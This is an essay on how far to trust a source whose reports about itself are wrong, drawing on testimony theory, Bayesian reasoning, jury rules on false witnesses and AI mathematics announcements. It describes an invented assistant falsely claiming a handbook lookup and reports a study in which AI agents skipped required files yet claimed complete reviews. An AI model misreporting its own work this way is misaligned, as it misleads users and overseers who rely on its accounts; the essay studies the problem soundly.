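# How far to trust a source whose reports about itself are wrong

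## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People get most of their beliefs from other people, books, instruments and, in recent years, computer programs that answer questions in ordinary sentences. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has a long literature on when it is reasonable to rely on such sources, and lawyers, psychologists and engineers have written about it too. In all of these fields, people who find an error in a source have to decide what to do with its other statements. This is especially hard when the error is about the source itself, because a source can be wrong about how it reached an answer even when the answer is correct.

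A *source*, or messenger, is anyone or anything that makes a statement, such as a witness, a bathroom scale or a chatbot. The *message* is the content of the statement, and whether it is true does not depend on the source.

### The laboratory assistant

In an invented case, a chemist uses an assistant program built on a language model, which is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The assistant has access to a calculator and the laboratory's reference books. The chemist asks for the boiling point of toluene, a common solvent, at about an eighth of normal air pressure. The assistant answers 52 °C and adds, "I looked this up in the handbook." The program's log, an automatic record of every file it opens and every calculation it runs, contains a calculation from a standard formula for that minute but no handbook lookup. The chemist then checks the printed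 handbook and finds 52 °C there too.

The boiling point is right, but the account of where it came from is false. This matters to her because she has another answer from the same program. That morning she asked whether a compound her group made last week, which no handbook lists, would keep over the weekend at room temperature. The reply was yes. The log for that exchange contains only the text of the reply. A stability test takes nine days, and making room in the freezer means throwing out a colleague's samples. She has until six o'clock to decide whether to rely on the answer.

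### Two arguments

One colleague tells her not to. The program produced a false sentence about something it had done seconds earlier, and whatever caused that is still in the program. Nobody has found the cause, so nobody knows what else it affects. A source that sometimes reasons badly or takes in wrong information may have a standing fault, and people discover such faults only where they are able to look. The chemist caught this one because a log happened to exist. This is the standing-fault argument, and some work in psychology supports it. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) hold that a claim known to be false should clearly change our view of the source's reliability, whether the source lied or merely erred. In their example, a doctor receives test results from a laboratory that has occasionally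 mixed up patients' materials, and should therefore be less confident in a diagnosis based on those results. If the same staff label all the tubes, it would be odd to limit that caution to the one kind of test in which somebody noticed a mix-up.

Another colleague replies that whether the compound decomposes depends on its bonds and the temperature of the room, not on the program's false remark about a handbook. This is the flawed-messenger argument. Its plainest version comes from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *Seq Rerun Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* summarises as saying that if the world's greatest fool announces that the sun is shining, that does not make it dark. The argument is also about fairness to ideas. Every source has made mistakes, and if one mistake were enough to dismiss everything else a source said, anyone could reject an unwelcome statement by finding an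 error in whoever made it, without ever examining the statement. Nor can the chemist get an answer by assuming the opposite of the program's reply. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a page on the LessWrong forum, points out that someone who answers true-or-false questions at random still gets half of them right, so bad reasoning does not yield conclusions that one can simply negate.

Both arguments are good, and they hardly conflict, because they answer different questions. The flawed-messenger argument concerns whether the compound is stable. The standing-fault argument concerns how strongly the program's yes supports the belief that it is. A statement lends support to the extent that its source would be more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. This support can fall to zero without changing whether the statement is true.

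*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* gives an example that separates the two questions. An archaeologist claims that the Zulus descend from Australians. Hardly anyone believes this, so a reader supposes that she must have found some new and interesting reason for it. Then the reader learns of a large religious community that believes its scripture teaches this descent. It now seems much more likely that the archaeologist is repeating a doctrine, so the reader's probability for the claim should fall. The reader has learned something about why she might make the claim, but nothing about the Zulus' ancestry. Philosophers call this undercutting evidence, which removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

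Mistakes come from using the argument for one question to settle the other. One such mistake is "The program was wrong about the handbook, so the compound will decompose." Another is "The truth does not depend on the program, so I can go on believing the yes as firmly as before," which is more tempting because it sounds open-minded. The chemist's only grounds for a view about the compound's future are the program's answer and whatever she knows of similar compounds. If the program's answer no longer counts as evidence, she is back to what she would have thought without asking.

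Philosophers disagree about how much trust a source deserves before anyone has found it to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a reductionist camp, which holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and a non-reductionist camp, which holds that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason not to. The disagreement matters less here because both camps agree that she should not believe a statement if she has an unanswered reason to think it false or unlikely to be true. Neither camp settles whether an error about a handbook is such a reason when the statement is about a compound.

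### Testimony and self-report

*Testimony* is a statement you are asked to believe because the source made it. A stranger who says that your hotel is three blocks down is giving testimony, because you have only her word for it. If she points at the hotel's sign instead, you can see for yourself and don't need to rely on her word.

Definitions of testimony vary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. A. J. Coady requires, among other things, that the speaker be competent to state the matter truly and that the statement be evidence for it. Elizabeth Fricker restricts neither the subject matter nor the speaker's relation to the facts. Fricker's wider definition is the useful one for a source caught in error. Under Coady's, the chemist would have to know whether the program is competent before she could call its reply testimony, and its competence is what she is trying to find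 out.

Recent papers disagree about whether a program can testify at all. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) distinguishes a mere source, such as a thermometer, which people check for calibration, from an informant, whom they challenge and whose retractions they accept. It argues that people in practice treat AI systems as informants. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues instead that a language model inherits the products of human testimony but lacks the standing of a testifier, because no speaker in the exchange takes responsibility for its output. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes a third approach, applying the tests that philosophers use for trustworthy speakers without attributing beliefs or intentions to the machine. The third approach is enough for the chemist, who can ask what reason the yes gives her without first deciding what sort of thing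 produced it, just as she could with a thermometer that had once misread.

A *self-report* is a statement by a source about its own states, reasoning or behaviour. "I locked the back door" is one, and it can be sincere but false. The note about the handbook is another. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, names reference and causation as the two conditions that decide whether a machine's self-report is evidence for what it reports. Roughly, the words must be about the state in question, and that state must have helped produce them. Šekrst traced the stock reply in which language models deny being conscious. It was almost absent from the text that the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used later. A sentence with that history is evidence about the dialogues. The handbook note could have a similar history, since chemists often write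 that they looked up a value in a handbook. If so, it was never a report of what the program had just done.

### Reliability and domain

*Reliability* is the share of a source's statements of a given kind that are true. If a mechanic has told you twenty things about your car and nineteen were true, the mechanic's reliability for statements about your car is 95 per cent.

The words "of a given kind" are the main difficulty. A *domain* is a class of statements grouped by subject or by the process that produces them. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Elizabeth Fricker imagines a mechanic who tells only truths about cars but is wildly wrong about driving directions. She also notes that a person may add small numbers reliably but go wrong on long columns of large ones. Both examples show that an overall score can hide large differences between kinds of statement. Reliability also depends on the setting.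 Fricker's bird-watcher always recognises robins in the garden at home but loses the ability on holiday in a place with a near-identical species, although nothing about the bird-watcher has changed.

The size of the domain in which the assistant program went wrong depends on how we group its statements. By subject, the false statement belongs with statements about the program's own actions, which are far from chemistry. But if we group statements by the process that produced them, it may belong with everything the program writes, because the same model produced both the note about the handbook and the "yes" about the compound. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such groupings the generality problem, and some of them think it has no general solution. Much of the disagreement between the chemist's two colleagues is about where to draw this line, and settling it takes evidence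 about the particular source.

Fricker distinguishes reliability as a track record from a stricter sense, in which a belief is reliable only if the same method could not easily have led to a similar false one. A program with an excellent record on well-known solvents might still easily go wrong on a compound that nobody has described. "Reliability" here means the share of statements that are true, because people can count that, but the stricter sense is a reason not to assume that a good score will hold on unfamiliar questions. Low scores can also mislead. On yes-or-no questions where the two answers are equally common, a source that is right half the time carries no information, while one that is right a tenth of the time carries a good deal, because a listener can believe the opposite. Collins and colleagues call this anti-reliability and give the example of a used-car dealer whose praise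 of one car over another is evidence against the praised car. This is an exception to the rule that one cannot learn by reversing a bad source, and it requires evidence that the source errs consistently in one direction.

### Kinds of error

An *input error* is an error in the information the source received. A shopper who misreads a price tag will get the wrong total even if she adds correctly. A *logic error* is a mistake in reasoning from correct information, as when the shopper reads every tag properly but forgets to carry a one. The type of error affects where to expect more errors. Bad eyesight will make the shopper misread other things too, but it won't affect her arithmetic.

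A *systematic error* has a standing cause and recurs under the same conditions, unlike a chance slip. A kitchen scale that shows 30 grams when empty will be off by 30 grams tomorrow too. A cook who misreads an accurate scale once has made a chance slip. The standing-fault argument depends on the error being systematic, and a single observation rarely shows whether it is.

Doubting a source in one domain because of its errors in another requires a *shared cause*, a feature of the source that produces errors in both. Someone who needs glasses misreads both bus numbers and menus, so a friend who has seen them misread bus numbers has good reason to read the menu to them. A kitchen scale can be wrong just as systematically, but its error gives no reason to doubt the kitchen clock.

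Real programs have made false reports much like the chemist's. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) lists everyday examples, such as "I verified the page" after the browser had timed out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave twelve language models, working as agents that open files and run commands by themselves, five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file untouched. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8 per cent ended with an explicit false claim of a complete review, and another 27.5 per cent with a report that did not mention the gap. The combined rate ranged from 59 per cent of incomplete runs for Claude Opus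 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

The files also contained planted defects. Runs with a false claim of completeness missed 58.2 per cent of them, against 32.4 per cent for runs that touched every file. The difference came from skipped reading rather than from unreliability spreading from self-reports to the work itself. Agents reported 83.2 per cent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8 per cent when they had not. An unread file both makes the claim of completeness false and hides the defect. Runs whose reports admitted the gap did even worse, missing 76.8 per cent, though admissions were most common in the job with the hardest defects to spot. The false claim is therefore informative about other statements that depend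 on the same reading.

The chemist cannot apply this directly to her case. Her program did the work for toluene but misdescribed it, and she does not know what work, if any, it did for the compound. She can start by asking whether accepting the program's "yes" depends on its credibility at all. If it does, she can ask what kind of error she caught and how far one such error should lower her trust. She can then ask whether the program's statements about itself and its statements about chemistry share a cause. If nobody knows, she can test whether errors in one domain tend to accompany errors in the other.

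## When a statement can be judged without trusting its source

The chemist did not need to trust the program about toluene, because she could check the handbook. She could also have redone the calculation in the log with a pocket calculator. The "yes" about the new compound came with nothing she could examine, so any reason it gave her to believe the compound would keep depended on how reliable she thought the program was.

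Some statements can be judged without trusting the person who makes them. If a stranger at a bus stop says that 8,633 is not a prime number because it is 89 times 97, anyone can check the multiplication. The same is true of a proof, or of a measurement that the listener can repeat. But if the stranger says that the last bus left five minutes ago, that is testimony, and believing it means trusting the stranger.

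Most statements combine parts the listener can check with parts the listener has to take on trust. A doctor who explains why a rash is probably an allergy gives an argument the patient can follow, but one premise may be that infections rarely cause rashes of this shape. The patient has to take that premise on trust, though another dermatologist would not. Each premise therefore has to be judged separately, and the result depends on what the listener can check.

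The chemist can rely a little less on trust by asking the program for reasons. If it replies that the compound contains none of the weak bonds that usually break at room temperature, and that two closely related compounds keep for months, she can examine the structure herself and look up the related compounds. She has reason to doubt the reply as an account of how the program reached its original "yes", because she has just caught it giving a false self-report. But the argument about the compound is as good as its premises, whether or not they had anything to do with that "yes".

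### When it is fair to attack the speaker

An *ad hominem* argument answers a statement by attacking the person who made it. The *genetic fallacy* is the related mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream. That is no reason to reject the structure, because chemists have a great deal of experimental evidence for it. If Kekulé had offered only the dream as evidence, it would have been fair to object that the idea came from a dream.

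Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*. They write that it is a fallacy to dismiss an argument because of its source, but that when a statement serves as evidence, the listener must also assess the speaker's reliability. They associate arguments with questions of value and evidence with questions of fact. That seems the wrong way to divide them, because it matters more whether the listener can examine the support for a statement. The factors of 8,633 are a matter of fact, yet the stranger's reliability is irrelevant once the listener has multiplied them.

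Much of the recent work on these arguments uses Bayes' rule, which gives how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Korb (2003) applied it to the traditional fallacies and found unrecognised merit in some of them. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, took an extreme case, the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler favoured it. On a Bayesian reading, its strength depends on how much more likely Hitler was to favour a bad policy than a good one. That makes it weak for motorways and stronger for policies towards minorities. In three experiments, people's ratings of the argument responded to the probabilities that Bayes' rule uses. This doesn't make the argument good in any particular case, but it suggests that people persuaded by an ad hominem are not always reasoning badly.

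### Undercutting and rebutting

Even a fair attack on a speaker has a limited effect. The standard way to describe the limit comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for a belief. Rebutting evidence is a reason to think the belief false. Undercutting evidence, like the news of the scripture about the Zulus, only removes the belief's support. In the usual example, a wall looks red, and then the viewer learns that red lamps are shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer much evidence of its color. If the person who painted the wall says it is white, that is rebutting evidence.

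One example comes from computer science, where a famous open question, P versus NP, is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article that claimed to prove that they cannot. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the argument falls far short of a proof because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for a certain logic problem. Their objection is no reason to think the conclusion is false, and most computer scientists, who believed it before the article appeared, could go on believing it for the same reasons. On the blog Computational Complexity (2025), critics called for the article to be withdrawn and for its publisher, Springer, to investigate how it had passed peer review. Neither passing peer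 review nor coming from a source with a bad reputation changes whether an argument is sound.

Authors sometimes report flaws in their own work. A two-sentence *Retraction Note* (2026) explains that an anonymous referee found a gap in the proof of a lemma on which every result in the paper relies. All those results could still be true, and someone may find another way to prove them.

### What discrediting a source does to a probability

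We can calculate the size of the effect for a yes-or-no claim. Suppose about three in ten compounds like the chemist's survive a weekend at room temperature. Before asking anyone, she should give hers a probability of 0.30, which statisticians call the *prior*. Now consider 100 such compounds and a source that answers "yes" or "no" for each. For simplicity, assume the source is equally accurate for the 30 that survive and the 70 that decompose.

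| Accuracy of the source | "Yes" for the 30 that keep | "Yes" for the 70 that decompose | Probability that a "yes" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 | 7 | 27/34 = 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 28 | 18/46 = 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 35 | 15/50 = 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 42 | 12/54 = 0.22 |

If the chemist took the program to be 90 per cent accurate and now thinks it no better than a coin toss, her probability should fall from 0.79 to 0.30. That is a big drop, and it may feel like learning that the compound will decompose. But 0.30 is where she started. To push her below it, the program would have to be wrong more often than right, and a false remark about a handbook is no evidence of that. (How far one error should move her estimate of the accuracy is a separate calculation.)

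At 0.30 she should still expect the compound to decompose, but only because most compounds like it do.

A single accuracy figure hides the fact that a source can miss most of the truth and still be worth hearing. In an experiment on this, Phillips and colleagues asked 60 people to imagine that petty cash had gone missing, with a 50 per cent chance of theft, and that employees had separately reported a theft. One employee, Chris, reports 95 per cent of real thefts, and another, Alan, reports only 15 per cent. When there was no theft, each still reports one 10 per cent of the time. A report from Chris is therefore 9.5 times as likely if there was a theft as if there was not, and it should raise the probability to about 90 per cent. A report from Alan is 1.5 times as likely, so his agreement should raise it further, to about 93 per cent. But people seem to let a weak witness reduce their confidence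 in a strong one. More than half of the participants did not increase their estimate when Alan agreed with Chris, and estimates for the pair were significantly lower than for Chris alone.

Collins and colleagues found something that looks similar. They compared two models of an unreliable source. In one, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, the source answers at random, so its statements carry no information. The other, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, also allows for anti-reliable sources like the used-car dealer. The researchers asked 91 people to rate how convincing various claims were from 0 to 10, then to rate them again after imagining a particular person making the claim. Reliable speakers, such as a nurse talking about cough remedies, raised the ratings by 1.9 points on average. Unreliable ones, such as an oven salesperson on commission and a five-year-old with a toy weather station,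 lowered them by 0.72.

The researchers took the drop as support for the second model, in which people treat a bad source's word as evidence of the opposite. That may be right for the salesperson, but it would be a strange way to treat the five-year-old, and the average combines the two. The drop could also have occurred because participants first saw each claim printed with no speaker, and people tend to give some credit to a plain printed sentence. Learning that the claim came from a child would remove that credit and return the rating to what it would have been if nobody had made the claim. The experiment can't distinguish this loss of credit from people treating a bad source's word as evidence of the opposite.

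### Whether an unreliable speaker can pass on knowledge

Philosophers have asked a related question about knowledge rather than probability, which is whether a speaker can pass on knowledge she doesn't have. Jennifer Lackey argues that she can, against the natural view that speakers can only pass on what they know. Her best-known example, from *Learning from Words* (2008), is a schoolteacher who rejects the theory of evolution on religious grounds but thinks it her duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. The teacher tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. Lackey argues that the children now know this, although the teacher doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it. On her view, listeners can gain knowledge from a speaker whose beliefs are wrong, as long as her statements are reliable.

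The example bears directly on sources that are wrong about themselves, even if the knowledge really comes from the biologists and the teacher only passes it on. If a pupil asked the teacher whether she believed the lesson, and she said yes to avoid a scene, her answer would be false, but the lesson would be as reliable as before because its content comes from the curriculum and doesn't depend on her opinion of it.

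Fricker asks whether someone can gain knowledge from a speaker who might easily have said something false. In her main example, Maud is having an affair. She sometimes comes home late from her lover and more often from the office, but she always tells her husband Cyril that she was working. She lies well, and until recently she was entirely honest. Fricker thinks that on an evening when Maud really was working, Cyril knows it. In her view, Maud had the knowledge and gave it to him, and he was lucky to have asked on an evening when she told the truth.

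She is less willing to grant that a listener gains knowledge from a speaker whose belief is true only by chance, because that speaker has no knowledge to pass on. She is most willing to grant it when the listener happens to ask the one well-informed person in a crowd of bad informants. She admits that these verdicts rest on intuition, and some readers will not share them.

Fricker is generous only until the listener finds out. If Cyril learns of the affair, he can no longer rationally trust Maud's account of a late evening with full confidence, even when she is telling the truth. The chemist is in the same position. The program's "yes" may well have come from a sound process, but she now has a reason to doubt it, and she needs something to answer that doubt, such as a proof or a measurement.

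### A proof from a fallible author

In October 2025, the vice president for science at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that the GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken the answers from the internet. As with the chemist's mistake, the false part of the announcement was about where the answers came from.

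Seven months later the company announced that a model had solved another problem, an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points. Anyone who rejected this claim because of the earlier blunder would have been wrong. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, outside experts looked at the method and called it "clever" and "elegant".

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Fortnow and Gasarch, "The Exponential Time Refutation", *Computational Complexity*, 2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ settings, so each added variable doubles the number. The hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that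 grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI's model found a method whose running time Aaronson (2026) gives as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), which is less than any exponential for large enough *n*.

OpenAI had also translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step. Anybody can download the files and run the check, and the outcome does not depend on who wrote them. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* likewise said of an earlier OpenAI result that a Lean proof removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics. Anthropic, a rival company, announced its own refutation on the same day, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so readers no longer had to rely on OpenAI at all.

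The refutation also had both of the effects that Pollock described. It rebutted the hypothesis, and it undercut hundreds of papers that had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Those problems may be as hard as everyone thought, but these papers no longer give a reason to think so.

A machine check of a proof doesn't cover every claim published with it. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten other proofs with Lean versions and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. The newsletter writer mvidmar pointed out that Lean could verify every logical step but not whether someone else had already written the arguments. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, complained about the paper's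 citations. A reader can accept all ten theorems and still treat the statements about cost and originality as testimony from a company that had been wrong about originality before.

### What still rests on trust

Checking a proof in Lean still requires some trust. Lean could contain a bug, but one commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thinks someone is more likely to translate the problem into Lean incorrectly, in which case the computer has checked a proof of something else. Another commenter adds that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalised. The Exponential Time Hypothesis result has a small mismatch of this kind. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the written paper does. The weaker bound is still enough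 to refute the hypothesis, but you have to read the formal statement to find that out.

Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* offers what its description calls a machine-verified proof that P is not equal to NP, which is still an open problem. The proof uses two axioms, statements that Lean accepts without checking. Mintpath describes them as classical results with published proofs, but if either is false as written, Lean's acceptance of the proof establishes nothing about P and NP. Until readers open the file, they are relying on Mintpath's word for what was verified.

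Even experts often don't check a proof themselves. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of one of the theorems that OpenAI's models later proved, presumes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof is correct because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization, after all", and adds that digesting it will take time. This is sensible, but he is still trusting a source. OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, by the count in Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, and the physicist Matt Strassler, writing in Planet Musings (2026), doubts that the world has enough experts to verify them all.

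A reader who cannot check an argument has to treat it as testimony, however rigorous it looks. An unchecked argument can mislead more than a bare assertion, because pages of symbols look like support. When a proof is public, the reader can rely on other people who have access to it, which is better than relying on its author. Competitors and sceptics have the files for the proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false and would be glad to find an error, so someone who knows no complexity theory can believe the result on that basis. This depends on people actually checking the proof. Three computer scientists who are organising a review of it, two of whom helped to propose the hypothesis, warned that nobody should take their participation as certification. One of them, Ramamohan Paturi, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that a company's announcement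 cannot replace the community's assessment.

The fact that nobody has refuted a claim also doesn't make it more likely to be true. If a stranger predicts next week's winning lottery numbers and turns out to be guessing, nobody has refuted the prediction, but its probability is still one in many millions.

The chemist's compound is a less hopeless case, at three in ten. If the program gives reasons, she can check them against the handbook before six o'clock. The reasons won't prove the statement, so how far she should believe it still depends partly on how accurate the program is. To estimate that accuracy, she needs to know what kind of error she caught.

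## Telling a lie from a mistake, and the courtroom rule on false witnesses

Suppose a neighbour tells you that the library is open until eight, but you arrive at seven and find it closed. He may have lied to get you out of the way. He may have read last year's timetable, or read the current one correctly but forgotten that the library closes early before a public holiday. He may have meant to say six. Or he may have had no idea and said eight because you seemed to want an answer.

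You have heard the same false statement in every case, but its cause decides which of his other statements you should now doubt.

If he lied, he had the same motive to lie about anything else that would keep you away from the hedge, such as whether there is a good film on afterwards. His opinion of the local plumber doesn't serve that purpose, so it is worth roughly what it was before, or perhaps slightly less, because you have also learned that he will lie to a neighbour over a hedge. American federal courts treat evidence of a motive differently from evidence of a dishonest character. A lawyer may call other witnesses to prove that someone has a motive to lie in the present case, but generally may not call them to prove old lies that show only a dishonest character. Character is a much vaguer guide than a present motive to what someone will say on a given day.

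Using the old timetable is an input error. It affects everything he took from that sheet, including the Saturday hours, and anything he worked out from those hours, however carefully. Instruments fail in the same way. If a freezer's temperature sensor reads three degrees low, the display, the alarm and the weekly report will all be wrong.

Forgetting the holiday is a logic error, so it also affects other conclusions he draws by the same steps, such as what time the post office closes that day. It gives you no reason to doubt what he says he saw from his window this morning.

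A slip of the tongue is no reason to doubt a speaker's other statements, because it has no lasting cause. But a single slip looks much like another kind of error, and someone who makes three in a conversation may be exhausted, which could cause more errors until he sleeps.

The last possibility is that the speaker answers without caring whether the answer is true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. This can happen whenever the speaker doesn't know the answer and has no reason to keep quiet. It is harder to contain than a lie because there is no particular motive to look for.

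People seem to guard against bullshit less than against lies. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, reports three experiments by the psychologist John Petrocelli and colleagues. In the first, 204 students gave statements more credit when the supposed speaker was a bullshitter than when he was a liar. That is reasonable, since a bullshitter isn't trying to say false things and is sometimes right. The second experiment, with 293 students, is more worrying. It relied on the tendency for repetition to make a statement feel truer. Some students learned only after a first reading that the author had included lies, and they corrected for the effect. Others, told at the same point that the author had written with no regard for truth, kept rating the repeated falsehoods as highly truthful. A warning before the first reading reduced the effect in every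 group. The third experiment found the same pattern after telling all the students that exactly half the statements were false. Petrocelli points out that the experiments attached labels to trivia, and that the students never watched a speaker actually being careless with the truth.

### False in one thing, false in everything

Courts have an old rule for witnesses caught in a falsehood, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything". Historians trace it in English common law to the Stuart treason trials of the late seventeenth century, where it appears so often that it is probably older. At that time it was a mandatory presumption, so the court had to treat a witness who had lied in testimony as unreliable.

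The strictness makes more sense given how courts then used the oath. According to Fisher's *The jury's rise as lie detector*, the early system depended on the oath's supposed divine power to compel the truth. It presumed that sworn evidence was true and avoided contests between sworn witnesses. Until about 1700, people accused of serious crimes could not call sworn witnesses. If a jury believes a witness because he has sworn, one false oath removes its reason to believe the rest of what he says.

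In 1809 Lord Ellenborough, chief justice of the King's Bench, refused to apply the rule categorically. The case concerned a conspiracy to accuse a man falsely of fathering a child. The mother, Hannah Stringer, testified that one of the conspirators was the real father and had persuaded her to swear against the other man. The defence objected that an admitted perjurer should not be heard. Ellenborough answered that a person who has sworn falsely about one fact may still feel bound by an oath later. The jury could disbelieve her entirely, but the judge could not exclude her evidence. A categorical rule would have excluded the witness best placed to expose the plot because of her part in it.

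Some American courts went on treating the rule as compulsory. North Carolina's highest court once ordered a new trial because a judge had told jurors they could believe part of a witness's testimony and reject the rest. The court later abandoned that reading, partly because a compulsory rule gives an absurd result when a witness swears to one story at a first trial and the opposite at a second, and the jurors are sure the second story is true. Believing it means concluding that the witness committed perjury at the first trial, so the rule would make the jurors reject testimony they believe.

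The courtroom rule on false witnesses survives mostly as a permission. Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Credibility of Witnesses*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, jurors who decide that a witness deliberately testified untruthfully about something important "may choose not to believe anything" that the witness said.

### The California instruction, condition by condition

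Under California's older jury instruction, jurors are to distrust the rest of a witness's testimony if the witness was wilfully false on a material point. They may reject all of it unless all the evidence persuades them that the witness probably told the truth on other points. The legal research company Alexi reproduces the instruction from a 2000 state supreme court decision.

The word "wilfully" excludes honest errors from the rule, whether they come from bad input, bad reasoning or slips. In *People v. Soto* (1881), Chief Justice Morrison quoted an Iowa court's explanation that false testimony may come from an honest mistake, a weak memory or a failure to understand the subject, none of which counts against a witness's honesty. It is less clear how jurors should treat a witness who didn't know the answer but gave one anyway.

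This condition is also the hardest to apply, because jurors have to decide what the witness believed. Fisher finds little evidence that ordinary people do much better than chance at telling truth from lies. The current version of the rule, in the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 226. Witnesses* (2025), applies only when a witness "deliberately lied about something significant". The Council separately warns jurors not to reject testimony automatically because of inconsistencies.

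The word "material" excludes falsehoods that make no difference to the case. A North Carolina court declined to apply the maxim to a witness who could not say whether a tree in the yard stood within a quarter of a mile of the house. Besides keeping the rule in proportion, the condition helps identify a witness's motive. A witness who lies about her age is probably protecting her vanity, which has no bearing on who fired the gun. If she lies about where the defendant was standing, she probably wants a particular verdict, and that gives her a reason to lie about the rest of the shooting too. Materiality is an imperfect guide to motive, since someone inventing a whole story also has to invent its trivial details.

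The word "may" makes it optional for jurors to reject a lying witness's whole testimony. The trial judge in *Soto* had told jurors that they were "at liberty" to discard all of it, and Morrison approved the wording because it left the choice to them. He contrasted it with an Illinois instruction that jurors "ought" to do so, which a higher court had found improper. California jurors still had to distrust the liar, but they could decide what to do about that distrust. In 1885 the California Supreme Court found fault with a trial judge who had changed "is to be distrusted" to "may be distrusted". Under the current, milder wording, jurors "should consider" disbelieving everything the witness said, or they may accept the parts they think are true and ignore the rest.

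The exception for other evidence lets jurors accept statements that no longer depend on the liar's word. If a perjurer says the car was blue, and two strangers and footage from a parking camera confirm it, the jurors can believe the car was blue without trusting the perjurer.

### For and against the rule

In *Li v. Holder*, an American asylum case, Bea and Christen (2013) took opposite sides on the rule. Enying Li, from China, claimed that police had detained and beaten her for attending a Christian house church, and that the authorities had earlier forced her to have an abortion. She said she had attended the church for nineteen months but had not been baptised because that required six to twelve months of practice. She also gave confused answers about when and why she had obtained her passport. An immigration judge disbelieved her about the church, and an appeals board held that this undermined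 the abortion claim too.

Bea, writing for the majority, upheld the board. He reasoned that the same person had testified to both claims, so her credibility was central to both. He also worried that if courts judged each claim separately, applicants could make as many as possible and hope that one came through without a contradiction. He cited another federal court, which had called the maxim "a natural and instinctive tool of the factfinder" and pointed out that asylum applicants often have little evidence besides their own word. Christen dissented, objecting that the majority was letting disbelief of one claim count against another that the inconsistencies did not concern.

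The best argument for Bea's result is about motive. Both claims had the same purpose, permission to stay in the country, so a lie in one is a reason to doubt the other. But this assumes a lie, and the judge had only an inconsistency. Someone who miscounts months, or who once expected to be baptized in six months and then put it off, would produce the same transcript. The argument from incentives is also about deterring liars, but a rule can deter them and still exclude many true statements. That argument doesn't help the chemist, because disbelieving the program won't deter it from anything.

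The majority also set aside earlier decisions in which nobody disputed the key fact. In one, a judge had disbelieved a woman's account of religious persecution, and she later feared punishment under China's one-child policy. Everyone agreed that she now had two children, so her credibility had little bearing on that fact.

Posner (2007), in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, shows how a judge can misapply the rule by not first deciding whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. Henry Kadia, a political activist from Cameroon, had given the date of an arrest as 8 January in testimony and 28 January in writing, more than four years after it happened. The immigration judge also suspected him of forging a supporting affidavit, because it and his own statement both contained the phrase "die heart supporter". "Die heart" is a common variant of "diehard" in Cameroon English, so two honest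 Cameroonians could easily have written it.

Posner faulted the judge for failing to separate material lies from innocent mistakes, trivial inconsistencies and harmless exaggerations. Witnesses fudge and misspeak all the time, he wrote, and if each lapse discredited everything else they said, few trials would reach a judgment. Even deliberate exaggeration was not decisive, because a man who claims six arrests and had three may still have good reason to fear going home. Posner did not conclude that Kadia was truthful, and he noted other anomalies that might have justified disbelief. He sent the case back because nobody could tell what the judge would have decided had he not made these mistakes. Normally the judge would then only have reviewed the existing record, but Posner ordered a new hearing because the questioning had also been defective. The judge had not asked about a key issue and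 then treated Kadia's silence on it as a contradiction.

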